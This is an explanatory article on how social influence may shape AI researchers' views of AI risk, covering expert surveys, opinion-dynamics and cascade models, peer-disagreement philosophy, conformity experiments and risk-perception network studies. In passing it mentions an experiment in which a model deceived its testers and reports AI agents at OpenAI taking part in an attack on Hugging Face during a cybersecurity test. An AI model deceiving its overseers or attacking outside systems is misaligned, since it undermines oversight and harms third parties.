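# Social influence on safety attitudes among AI researchers

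## What AI researchers say about risk, and what social influence means

AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some think advanced AI could lead to human extinction, while others regard that idea as a distraction from existing harms such as fraud and disinformation. They also disagree about how much effort should go into AI safety research, meaning work that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable. These views may come partly from social influence, meaning that a researcher starts or stops worrying because of what colleagues, friends or famous scientists think. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because few studies have tested it on AI researchers and much of the best evidence comes from other groups, including members of the public, medical faculty, judges and forecasters.

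Surveys give very different impressions of what AI researchers think about risk, depending on the questions asked.

### What the surveys found

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues analysed the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), using answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. The team wrote to every author whose address it could find and offered $50 to take part. About 15% of those it reached answered at least one question, according to AI Impacts' page on the survey, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

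Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about catastrophe. The most general version asked how likely it is that progress in AI will one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. A version limited to the next 100 years also had a median of 5%. A third version, which asked only about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, had a median of 10%.

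That last result is odd, because a catastrophe that happens because people lose control of AI is also a catastrophe that AI causes, so the narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one. But different people answered each version, and the share who gave a probability of at least 10% was only slightly higher for the version about control (51%) than for the plain version (47%). Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median rose from 5% to 10% once that share passed half.

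The same caution applies to the next round, which AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 and released in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, gives a response rate of 10% and a final sample of 1,580. The median answer to the plain question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with roughly 47% in 2023 when each version is weighted by its number of respondents. So a fairly modest shift in opinion, or in who replied, was enough to double the median. Portfolio also reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the team drew its list. The answers also predate developments in AI in 2025 and 2026.

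*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from a team at University College London (UCL), reports very different results. In June and July 2024, the team surveyed researchers who had written AI preprints, and analysed 4,260 responses. Instead of requesting probabilities, the survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%) were all more common, and no single worry dominated. In the same survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

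The two surveys' questions measure different things, so neither survey refutes the other. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and the chance of a flood of fake news at close to 100%, could truthfully write "misinformation" in answer to the UCL team's question. AI Impacts' own respondents also ranked false information first when Grace and colleagues asked them in 2023 how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Its spread drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 86%, while scenarios involving powerful AI with the wrong goals came well down the list. In the 2024 round, the figures were 83% for false information and less than 50% for the scenarios with the wrong goals.

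The 3% figure also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from "existential risk" (3.4%). The four categories add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. This total is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into up to three categories and some people who wrote about control may not have had a catastrophe in mind.

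A later study shows both patterns in a single group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025, including policy and governance specialists as well as researchers. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than extinction. Yet IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that when the same experts picked their top three concerns, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

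Question format probably does not explain the whole contrast. Who answers can also matter a great deal, and the UCL sample was broader than AI Impacts', including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same extinction question to the audience of an event at Harvard University, and the median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range. Self-selection is likely to be a large part of the difference, since the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, but the wording and answer format also differed slightly, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

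### Criticism of the AI Impacts surveys

Some AI researchers think the AI Impacts numbers are a product of the people who collect them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published early in 2024, gathered their objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, pointed out that the list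 of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they do the most good and has come to treat AI as a leading threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told Scientific American that this criticism was "probably hard to head off", but that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting extinction from AI.

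Grace gave a fuller reply in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have decided whether to take part based on their views about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few sceptics could have dropped out partway. She notes that much of the funding went to paying respondents, in order to bring in people with no special interest in the subject. Her best evidence is that the median answer was also 5% among people who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

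This deals fairly well with the worry that a committed minority drives the result. It does less to answer the worry about framing, and in one way it strengthens that worry, because if people who have barely considered a question give the same number as everyone else, many of them may be making up the number when asked. AI Impacts itself discusses an experiment in which respondents saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were almost a million times lower. Grace doubts that the effect would hold up widely and notes that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed it only once. But she accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent across framings, and that it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind rather than some other disaster of similar size.

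O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL also object to framing, arguing that a survey which treats researchers as forecasters hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace has criticised the UCL survey for a response rate of 4%. The UCL team puts the rate at 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5% of those invited finished it, and about 4% are in the analysed sample. Of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023, 14% reached the last question.

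The surveys still show that substantial worry about extreme outcomes is common among AI researchers and that it is seldom their main worry. But a stated estimate such as "5%" can change with the wording of the question. Someone whose estimate changes this way may also be easily swayed by hearing what a respected colleague thinks. To detect that influence, a study has to use exactly the same question before and after mentioning the colleague's view.

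### Three safety attitudes

A researcher's "safety attitude" can mean their estimate of AI risk, the priority they give to safety work, or their willingness to speak or act on safety. One can change without the others. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median probability that respondents gave to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes stayed at 5% between 2016 and 2023, while the share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% to 70%. That share was 72% in the 2024 survey.

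Researchers can consider a problem important without wanting to work on it. The 2023 survey presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system may pursue the goal its designers wrote down at the expense of everything they forgot to mention. AI Impacts found that 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

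People with similar estimates of the risk can differ in their willingness to speak. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then wrote on X that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report by SMARTmania, describes a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%. Nanda stays in his job because he believes his work reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, another interviewee, left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real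 government oversight.

Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and most of those who agreed to take part had something they wanted to say, so the series cannot show what laboratory staff in general believe. Still, a figure of 10% is no longer unusual among AI researchers. It was the median answer in the 2024 survey, although that question had no time limit and also covered outcomes short of extinction, so Hubinger's claim is much stronger. Very few of the respondents who gave 10% or more on the questionnaire have said so publicly under their own names.

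### Influence, persuasion and other explanations

Suppose a researcher joins a laboratory where most of her colleagues are worried about AI, and a year later she is worried too. Her colleagues seem to have influenced her, but "influenced" could mean several things.

Social influence is a change in a person's judgement or behaviour caused by learning what others think or do. It takes two main forms. Informational influence means moving towards other people's opinion because one takes it as evidence about what is true. The new researcher might reason that thirty competent people who work with these systems every day have probably noticed something she has not, and raise her own estimate of the risk without hearing any argument. Normative influence means moving towards others' opinion to gain approval or avoid disapproval. She might see colleagues roll their eyes at sceptics, and then keep her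 doubts to herself or start to sound more worried than she is.

Persuasion is a change of mind caused by arguments or evidence, rather than by knowing that someone else holds a view. If a colleague shows a researcher an experiment in which a model deceived its testers, and she checks the result and finds it alarming, the experiment has persuaded her. A stranger's paper could have done the same. In practice the categories overlap, because colleagues influence which papers she hears about, and her respect for them affects how long she considers an argument before dismissing it.

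Her colleagues may also have had no effect. She may have chosen this laboratory because she was already inclined to worry, or everyone inside and outside it may have seen the same news. In July 2026, for example, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, which might worry any AI researcher even without hearing a colleague's opinion.

These explanations predict different things if she answers an anonymous survey, or if she moves to a laboratory where few people are worried:

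| Why she is worried | In an anonymous survey | After moving to an unworried laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments she heard | Still worried | Still worried, unless she meets good counterarguments |
| Trust in colleagues' judgement | Still worried | Less worried, if she trusts the new colleagues as much as the old |
| Wish to fit in | Less worried than she sounds at work | Sounds less worried soon after arriving |
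| Choice of employer | Still worried | Still worried, and unlikely to have wanted the move |
| The same news reaching everyone | Still worried | Still worried, as are others who followed the news |

Asking people anonymously mainly tests whether they state a view in order to fit in. The 2026 study of 272 experts used anonymity for this purpose. Participants rated each risk anonymously, saw how their peers had reasoned, and then revised their answers. This limits the pressure to conform, but participants can still easily be persuaded by their peers or trust their peers' judgement over their own. The test is also imperfect because someone who has voiced a worry for a year in order to fit in may have come to believe it, and would then report it anonymously too.

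Existing surveys offer weak evidence for two of the other explanations, arguments and shared news. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. Arguments could explain this correlation, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. The correlation is also hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' finding that people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as the whole sample. The evidence for shared news comes from AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, between which ChatGPT came out. The 2023 respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task 13 years sooner than the 2022 respondents had. Such a large shift across the whole field in about a year is hard to attribute to local colleagues alone, though researchers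 may well have watched one another's reactions to the news.

A researcher's change of jobs reveals more about social influence than an anonymous survey about trust in colleagues, because it replaces the people whose opinions she treats as evidence. Their influence depends on what she thinks they believe, and she may be wrong about it. The larger difficulty is that researchers choose their moves. Someone whose worry has already faded may leave for a less worried laboratory, and anyone who saw only the result would wrongly attribute the change to her new colleagues. Statistical methods exist for separating influence from this kind of selection, but they need a record of what she believed before she moved.

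## How a colleague's opinion enters a judgement

A researcher who trusts her colleagues' judgement still has to decide how far to move towards their opinions. The simplest method is to average. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, then learns that five equally informed colleagues all put it at 20%. If she weights all six estimates equally, her new estimate is (5 + 5 × 20) / 6 = 17.5%.

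This is a large shift for someone who has heard no new argument. It makes sense if all six have seen roughly the same evidence and each has misread it in a different way, because unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out in an average. Shared mistakes don't cancel out, and five colleagues who learned about AI risk from the same papers, or from each other, may all be wrong in the same direction.

### When five colleagues count as one

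Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n colleagues are equally accurate, none leans systematically high or low, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average estimate is then only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates.

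With five colleagues and a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. The researcher should therefore count herself as one person and her five colleagues together as 1.2 people, which gives (5 + 1.2 × 20) / 2.2, or about 13%. Adding more colleagues of the same kind would hardly change the result, because a group of any size counts as at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 independent people. Even a thousand colleagues at 20% would move her only to 13.3%.

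The 13% answer assumes that her error is unrelated to her colleagues' errors. If she learned about AI risk from the same papers as everyone else, her error probably correlates with theirs. When all six people's errors correlate equally, no one's opinion deserves extra weight and the best estimate goes back to 17.5%, although it is much less reliable than an average of six independent opinions. So she has reason to discount the group's agreement only if she formed her own view independently of theirs.

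Averaging can also move her too little. Suppose everyone started at 5%, and two colleagues then ran separate experiments, each of which justified raising the estimate to 20%. Each result multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 4.75. If the experiments are independent, someone who knows about both should go to about 54%, far higher than anyone's current estimate. Averaging suits people who interpret the same evidence differently, but people who hold different evidence do better to exchange it.

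Nobody knows how strongly AI researchers' errors correlate. Measuring this requires knowing what the errors were, and no one can yet check an estimate of the risk of human extinction against the outcome. Agreement alone does not show that errors are correlated, since people also agree when they are all correct.

### What happens when people keep talking

Colleagues usually hear each other's views many times. The DeGroot model is the standard way to represent this. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's latest opinions, including their own. Each person's weights add up to one and show how much they trust each of the others. If two researchers start with estimates of 1% and 25% and give their own opinion and the other's equal weight, both are at 13% after one round.

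The outcome depends heavily on who listens to whom. In a hypothetical team, the leader's estimate is 25% and four junior researchers' estimates are 1%. Each junior gives half the weight to the leader's estimate and half to her own, while the leader gives half to his own and splits the rest among the juniors'. The plain average of the five estimates is 5.8%, but after one round everyone is at 13%, because the leader's original estimate counts for half of each new one. That weight would be sensible if he knew as much as the four juniors combined, but if he knows no more than any one of them, the team loses much of the information in the juniors' estimates.

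The DeGroot model has an obvious problem, which is that people who talk to each other for years often go on disagreeing. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen therefore added a lasting attachment to each person's first opinion. As *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) sets out their rule, a person's new opinion is

s × (weighted average of the group's current opinions) + (1 − s) × (own first opinion),

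where s is the person's susceptibility, a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a susceptibility of 0 never moves, and someone with a susceptibility of 1 behaves as in the DeGroot model.

If the same two researchers still weight each other equally but have a susceptibility of 0.2, the average of their opinions is 13%, so the first moves to 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.4% and the second to 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 25 = 22.6%. This closes a fifth of the gap between them. The average is still 13%, so further rounds change nothing.

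Low susceptibility can have causes other than stubbornness. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) points out that the fixed opinion in the model need not be the one a person started with, and may come from the media or another outside source. Two researchers who read different things every week would keep being drawn towards different opinions, however open they were to each other.

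*Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes the fixed component as a person's innate opinion and the changing one as the opinion they express. On that reading, the first researcher might tell colleagues 3.4% while still privately believing 1%.

The effect of a colleague's opinion also depends on whether the first opinion stays fixed from one discussion to the next. In one version of the model in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025), people start each discussion with the opinion they held at the end of the last. The gap between the two researchers then shrinks by a fifth every time, and after ten discussions they are at about 11.7% and 14.3%. A small influence could therefore add up over years in the same laboratory. However, forecasters with opposing views on AI risk did not converge after weeks of argument, which suggests that first opinions can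 persist more than this version of the model assumes.

### Why later agreement may add no evidence

In the averaging models, people know each other's opinions, but in practice they often see only what others do. A researcher may know that several respected colleagues have moved into safety work without knowing why. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how a group of sensible people can go wrong in this situation. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model of herd behaviour, published the same year.

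Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to switch to safety work, and switching is equally likely to be a good or a bad idea. Each has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way 75% of the time. They can see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

1. Ann's evidence favours switching, so she switches.
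2. Ben can tell from her choice what her evidence was. His own evidence also favours switching, so he switches too. If it had pointed the other way, the two pieces would have cancelled out and he would have tossed a coin.
3. Cara's evidence is against switching. But she knows that Ann's evidence was favourable and that Ben's probably was, so even after counting her own she puts the chance that switching is a good idea at about 58%. She switches.
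4. Dan sees three people switch. But Cara would have switched whatever her evidence was, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and switches regardless of his own evidence, as does everyone after him.

This is an informational cascade, in which people reasonably ignore their own evidence and follow those before them. An outside observer should put the chance that switching is a good idea at 81% after Ben's choice, and still at 81% after the hundredth person's. So with evidence of this quality, about one cascade in five ends in the wrong answer, even though the group together has more than enough evidence to find the right one.

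Cascades are also fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that a single public result can break a cascade, even if it is slightly weaker evidence than each person holds privately, because everyone's behaviour rests on the evidence of the first one or two people. After such a result, the next researcher has reason to consult her own evidence again, however many people have already switched.

The order in which people choose also matters. If the person with the best evidence chooses first, everyone else copies that choice immediately, even if that evidence is only slightly better, and the group learns nothing from anyone else. A well-informed person who chooses later can break a mistaken cascade, because they are more inclined to trust their own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that groups might do better if the least expert members decided first, though they admit it is hard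 to see how this order would arise by itself.

How much of this applies to AI researchers depends on how much of each other's evidence they can see. They publish experiments and argue about them, and this shared evidence can accumulate and eventually overturn an early mistake. People also reveal more of their evidence when they give a precise number than when they make a yes-or-no choice. Someone who says "12%" after hearing two colleagues say "20%" shows that she has some contrary evidence, whereas Cara's choice hid hers. Cascades therefore seem more likely to affect researchers' visible choices, such as which field to enter, than their carefully stated estimates of risk. Signing a public appeal is another yes-or-no choice, though people may also wait for others to sign because signing is safer in a group.

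*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews three decades of work on how people learn from others. The outcomes it describes range from efficient pooling of what people know to a complete halt in learning, so the theory does not imply that learning from others usually fails.

### The dispute over disagreement between peers

So far the researcher has treated her own opinion as one among several, and philosophers disagree about whether she should. Their debate concerns "epistemic peers", people who are equally well placed to judge a question, usually because they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it.

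Conciliationists think that peers who disagree should move towards each other. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One works out that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they have disagreed, they have been right equally often. Christensen thinks that each friend should now regard the two answers as about equally likely. He also imagines two weather forecasters with equally good records who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. He thinks each has a reason to revise their forecast, even though neither can point to a mistake.

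The most demanding version is the equal weight view, which Adam Elga also defends. Under this view, two peers who give a claim probabilities of 30% and 70% should both move to 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) breaks the view down into three premises. Opponents, many of whom think a person can reasonably keep their original opinion, have attacked each one.

Defeat is the premise that a peer's disagreement gives you a reason to think you are mistaken. Peter van Inwagen resists it by suggesting that you may have an insight that your peer lacks and that you cannot put into words. The usual reply is that your peer may have such an insight too. Others resist Defeat by holding that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one conclusion, so that neither person has made a mistake.

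Christensen tests that idea with two doctors who disagree about a dangerously ill patient. One thinks a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment is 65% likely, while the other thinks it is 35% likely and prefers a different treatment. The first doctor can hardly say that her colleague's estimate is as reasonable as hers and then prescribe the painful treatment simply because she happened to arrive at the higher number. A researcher would face the same problem if she wanted to halt a project based on her own estimate while granting that a colleague's much lower one was equally well supported.

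Equal Weight is the premise that your peer's opinion counts for as much as your own. Some philosophers, including Richard Foley and Ralph Wedgwood, think people are entitled to a basic trust in their own faculties that they need not extend to anyone else. But this argument seems too broad, because it would also allow a beginner to ignore an expert.

The remaining premise, Independence, is that you may not discount a peer's opinion merely because your own reasoning led you to a different one. You need a separate reason, such as knowing that your friend has had too much wine. Elga argues for this by imagining a long series of disagreements. If you could favour your own answer each time, you would eventually conclude that you were the better judge, and your only evidence would be that you had kept favouring your own answers.

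The difficulty comes with extreme cases, such as Jennifer Lackey's example of a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4. Lackey thinks it would be absurd to become any less sure of the sum, and concludes that people who have very strong grounds for a belief can use it to judge whether someone is a peer at all. Christensen gives a counterexample to the idea that strong grounds are enough. You can be almost certain that a friend's lottery ticket has lost, but you should still take him seriously when he checks the numbers and says he has won.

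Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two people study the same evidence, and one becomes 80% confident in a claim while the other becomes 20% confident. If they must both move to 50%, it makes no difference which of them interpreted the evidence correctly. Kelly then imagines two people who misread evidence that supports 30% confidence, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. They compare notes and settle on 80%. Kelly finds it implausible that this conversation could make their confidence reasonable when it was unreasonable before.

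Christensen answers that the pair responded reasonably to learning each other's opinion, but their belief is still flawed because of how they first read the evidence. This seems a fair description of what could happen in a laboratory. Two colleagues who are both overconfident that AI is safe, or that it is deadly, can each respond sensibly to the other and still end up badly wrong.

Kelly argued in 2005 that two conflicting opinions cancel out and leave the original evidence to settle the matter. By 2010 he had accepted that people should usually adjust their views somewhat when a peer disagrees, though how much also depends on how well each person reasoned in the first place. That is probably true, but it is hard to act on, because someone who has misread the evidence normally feels just as sure as someone who has read it well. Justin defends the conciliatory view in *More Hope for Conciliationism*,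 while noting that other philosophers have already written its "obituary".

### Who counts as a peer on AI risk?

The restaurant and weather examples work because the people in them have track records. Kelly remarks that these are much easier to find for weather forecasting than for metaphysics. Existential catastrophe from AI is closer to metaphysics in this respect, since it has never happened and nobody can have a record of predicting it. A researcher could check how well her colleagues have predicted recent AI progress, but that skill may not carry over to predicting human extinction.

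She could use other signs of expertise instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists four besides track records: the arguments people give, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, and their interests and biases. Each is of limited use here. Credentials in machine learning show that someone can build AI systems, which is only part of what the question requires. Other experts may agree because they share a source, as with the five colleagues. Many people on both sides have a financial or professional interest in the answer. And if she judges her colleagues by their arguments, she is relying on her own reasoning about the disputed question, which Independence forbids.

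In many disagreements, then, she will not know whether a colleague is better or worse placed than she is. According to the encyclopedia, it is plausible that she should respond as she would to a peer, much as two people who cannot tell which of them is heavier might as well act as if they weighed the same.

Elga imagines two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about most of the related questions, so each already has grounds, from her own point of view, for doubting the other's judgement. Neither regards the other as a peer on this subject, however clever and well informed she thinks her friend is, so the equal weight view does not require either to give the other's opinion as much weight as her own.

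Views on AI risk are probably tied to views on other disputed questions in the same way. Two researchers who disagree about extinction are likely to disagree about how quickly AI will improve, and about how much experiments on today's systems reveal about later ones. If each gives most weight to people she thinks are right about those questions, she will mostly learn from people who already share her outlook. The field could then divide into camps that hardly influence each other, even if no one in it is especially closed-minded. Elga stresses that people should still listen to opposing arguments, since his point concerns only how much the mere fact of disagreement should change their views.

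### Pressure to agree

Everyone described so far moves towards other people's opinions because those people might know something. People also go along with a group to avoid standing out. In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked American college students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Students who judged alone almost never got it wrong. But Asch put each student in a group whose other members were working for him and gave the same wrong answer aloud. Many students gave the group's answer at least some of the time, although plenty never did.

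Some of those who gave in later told Asch that they had begun to doubt their eyes. Others had known the group was wrong but had not wanted to be the odd one out. Students conformed much less when they wrote down their answers privately after hearing the group, which suggests that a good part of the effect came from having to disagree publicly. A single ally who gave the right answer also made it much easier to resist.

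Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard separated the two kinds of influence more directly in 1955, and the terms "informational" and "normative" social influence come from their paper. Students did a similar task either face to face or behind partitions, where they answered by pressing a button and believed their answers were anonymous. Anonymity reduced conformity without eliminating it. Students conformed more when the experimenters offered a prize to the most accurate group, which gave each student a reason not to let the others down.

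Both kinds of influence were therefore at work. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that people rely more on others when they are less sure of their own judgement. They also predict that agreement based on a cascade will remain easy to upset, however many people join it, while agreement based on disapproval of dissenters will tend to harden as the group grows.

Asch's students were judging lines among strangers, with almost nothing at stake, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about AI researchers. Both kinds of influence may well be stronger in an AI lab. A researcher cannot see the chance of a catastrophe the way Asch's students could see the lines, so she has more reason to rely on other people's judgement. She also has to keep working with her colleagues, and some of them may affect her career. But scientists can earn a reputation by showing that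 their colleagues are wrong, which gives some of them a motive to disagree that Asch's students did not have.

Deutsch and Gerard also found that students who wrote down their own answer before hearing anyone else's were much less likely to conform, even when they expected to throw the paper away. A researcher who records her estimate of AI risk before asking her colleagues for theirs may likewise be harder to sway. That protects her from the pressure to fit in, but it could make her slower to learn from colleagues who know something she doesn't.

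## Network studies of risk perception, and the problem of shared causes

Colleagues have some choice about whom they talk to, unlike the strangers in Asch's experiment. Several research teams have studied how opinions about danger spread through real communities, mostly among the public. People's fears often resemble those of the people around them, but it is much harder to show that one person's fear caused another's.

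### How worry spreads between people

Scherer and Cho (2003), in *A Social Network Contagion Theory of Risk Perception*, studied people involved in a local conflict over the cleanup of a hazardous waste site. They compared a table of the social ties between people with a table of their risk perceptions, and found that people with ties to each other tended to see the risk similarly. They describe these groups as people who "share, and perhaps create," similar perceptions. The "perhaps" is important because people who fear a waste site also have a reason to seek each other out.

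In a stronger study, *Social Networks, HIV/AIDS and Risk Perceptions*, Behrman, Kohler and Watkins (2003) asked the same people in rural Kenya and Malawi twice, about three years apart, how worried they were about catching HIV. In Kenya, 545 women and 408 men took part in both rounds. In Malawi, the team interviewed 1,541 women and 1,065 men in 1998 and followed up in 2001. Participants said how many people they had chatted with about AIDS, then described up to four of them, including how worried each one seemed. Almost nobody in these villages had taken an HIV test, so people had to judge their risk from hints such as a neighbour's illness or a husband's behaviour. AI researchers also have to judge a danger that they cannot measure directly.

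The team surveyed people twice, so they could use a fixed-effects analysis, which compares changes in each person's network with changes in that person's worry. If a woman is anxious by nature and prefers anxious friends, this should affect both of her answers equally and drop out when one is subtracted from the other. But a recent scare might make someone more worried and also lead them to seek out worried people. The team therefore used facts from the first survey, mainly the size and mix of each person's network, to predict how the network would change, and tested whether the predicted change went along with a change in worry.

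On this analysis, each additional worried contact raised a woman's own worry by 0.23 points on a 1–4 scale in Kenya and by 0.11 points on a 1–3 scale in Malawi. Most of the effect came from the first such contact, who added 0.54 points in Kenya and 0.18 in Malawi, while each further one added less than 0.1. The pattern was much the same for men. Calm contacts could matter just as much as worried ones, though Behrman and colleagues emphasise the latter. In Malawi, a woman's first contact who was not worried at all lowered her worry by 0.36 points, twice as much as the first very worried contact raised it.

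A simpler analysis that ignored how people choose their contacts gave an estimate that was too low in Kenya (0.16 instead of 0.23) and too high in Malawi. So selection can make influence look weaker than it is, as well as stronger. The journal version, *Social Networks and HIV/AIDS Risk Perceptions* (2007), reached the same main conclusion, that networks affect risk perceptions even after allowing for unobserved differences between people.

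Respondents to the Kenyan survey also reported whether they had discussed the risk of AIDS with their husband or wife. Each additional contact made such a discussion about 4 percentage points more likely for women and 5 to 6 points more likely for men, whether or not the contact was worried. Conversations about a danger may therefore make people more willing to raise it themselves without making them more afraid of it. If the same is true in AI laboratories, colleagues could affect a researcher's willingness to speak about safety without changing her estimate of the risk.

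The study's main weakness is that it relied on participants to say how worried their friends were. A woman who was unusually worried during the first survey might have described her friends as more worried than they were. By the second survey, both answers would tend to return to normal, and it would look as though calmer friends had calmed her. Using the first survey to predict later changes does not solve this, because her temporary worry affects the prediction too. The study also cannot separate the effect of a friend's opinion from the effect of her news. A friend who says she is worried may also mention a recent death in the village, which is itself evidence of the risk.

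Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, recorded participants' conversations, so they could see exactly what people told each other. They ran 15 chains of about ten people each in a laboratory. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial chemical whose safety is controversial, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

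Most of the facts soon disappeared. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, and only three reached the end, all of them distorted. Different chains also drifted to different topics, from Greenpeace protests to breastfeeding. The general tone survived better than the content, and warnings survived better than reassurances. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to pass on relatively more of the warnings, although the correlation was weak (0.25).

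Listeners moved about 45% of the way from their earlier view towards the tone of what they had just heard, which would be a susceptibility of 0.45 in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. That is probably too high, because almost nobody had heard of triclosan, so the "earlier view" was a person's concern about chemicals in food and cosmetics. Someone whose first answer was low by chance would start further below the message and tend to give a higher answer the second time, so some movement towards the message would appear even if the message had no effect.

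AI researchers can usually read the original paper, so they should lose fewer facts than a chain of strangers would. But a computer vision researcher may know a safety experiment only from a colleague's summary. She could easily forget the details and remember that her colleague found it alarming or silly.

Most other research on the subject is less informative about causes. *Making sense of risk together* (Perlstein, 2026) reviews 60 studies, all published before 2022, of how discussing a risk relates to people's perception of it. More discussion went with greater perceived risk in 32 studies and with lower perceived risk in 12, while 16 found no significant relationship. Most of the studies treated discussion as the cause, but only three were experiments that could test this. The review also left out professional conversations between experts, so it provides little evidence about laboratories.

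### The social amplification of risk

The triclosan experiment was a rare direct test of an older theory. In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues asked why risks that technical experts consider minor can cause strong public concern and large economic costs. *The social amplification of risk* proposed that a hazard interacts with psychological, social, institutional and cultural processes, which can strengthen or weaken the public's response.

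*Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19* summarises how people pick out certain features of an event, interpret them, and pass their interpretation on to others, who do the same. Kasperson and colleagues call each person, group or organisation that does this an "amplification station". The responses can cause harm far beyond the original damage, such as higher insurance costs or a loss of trust in institutions.

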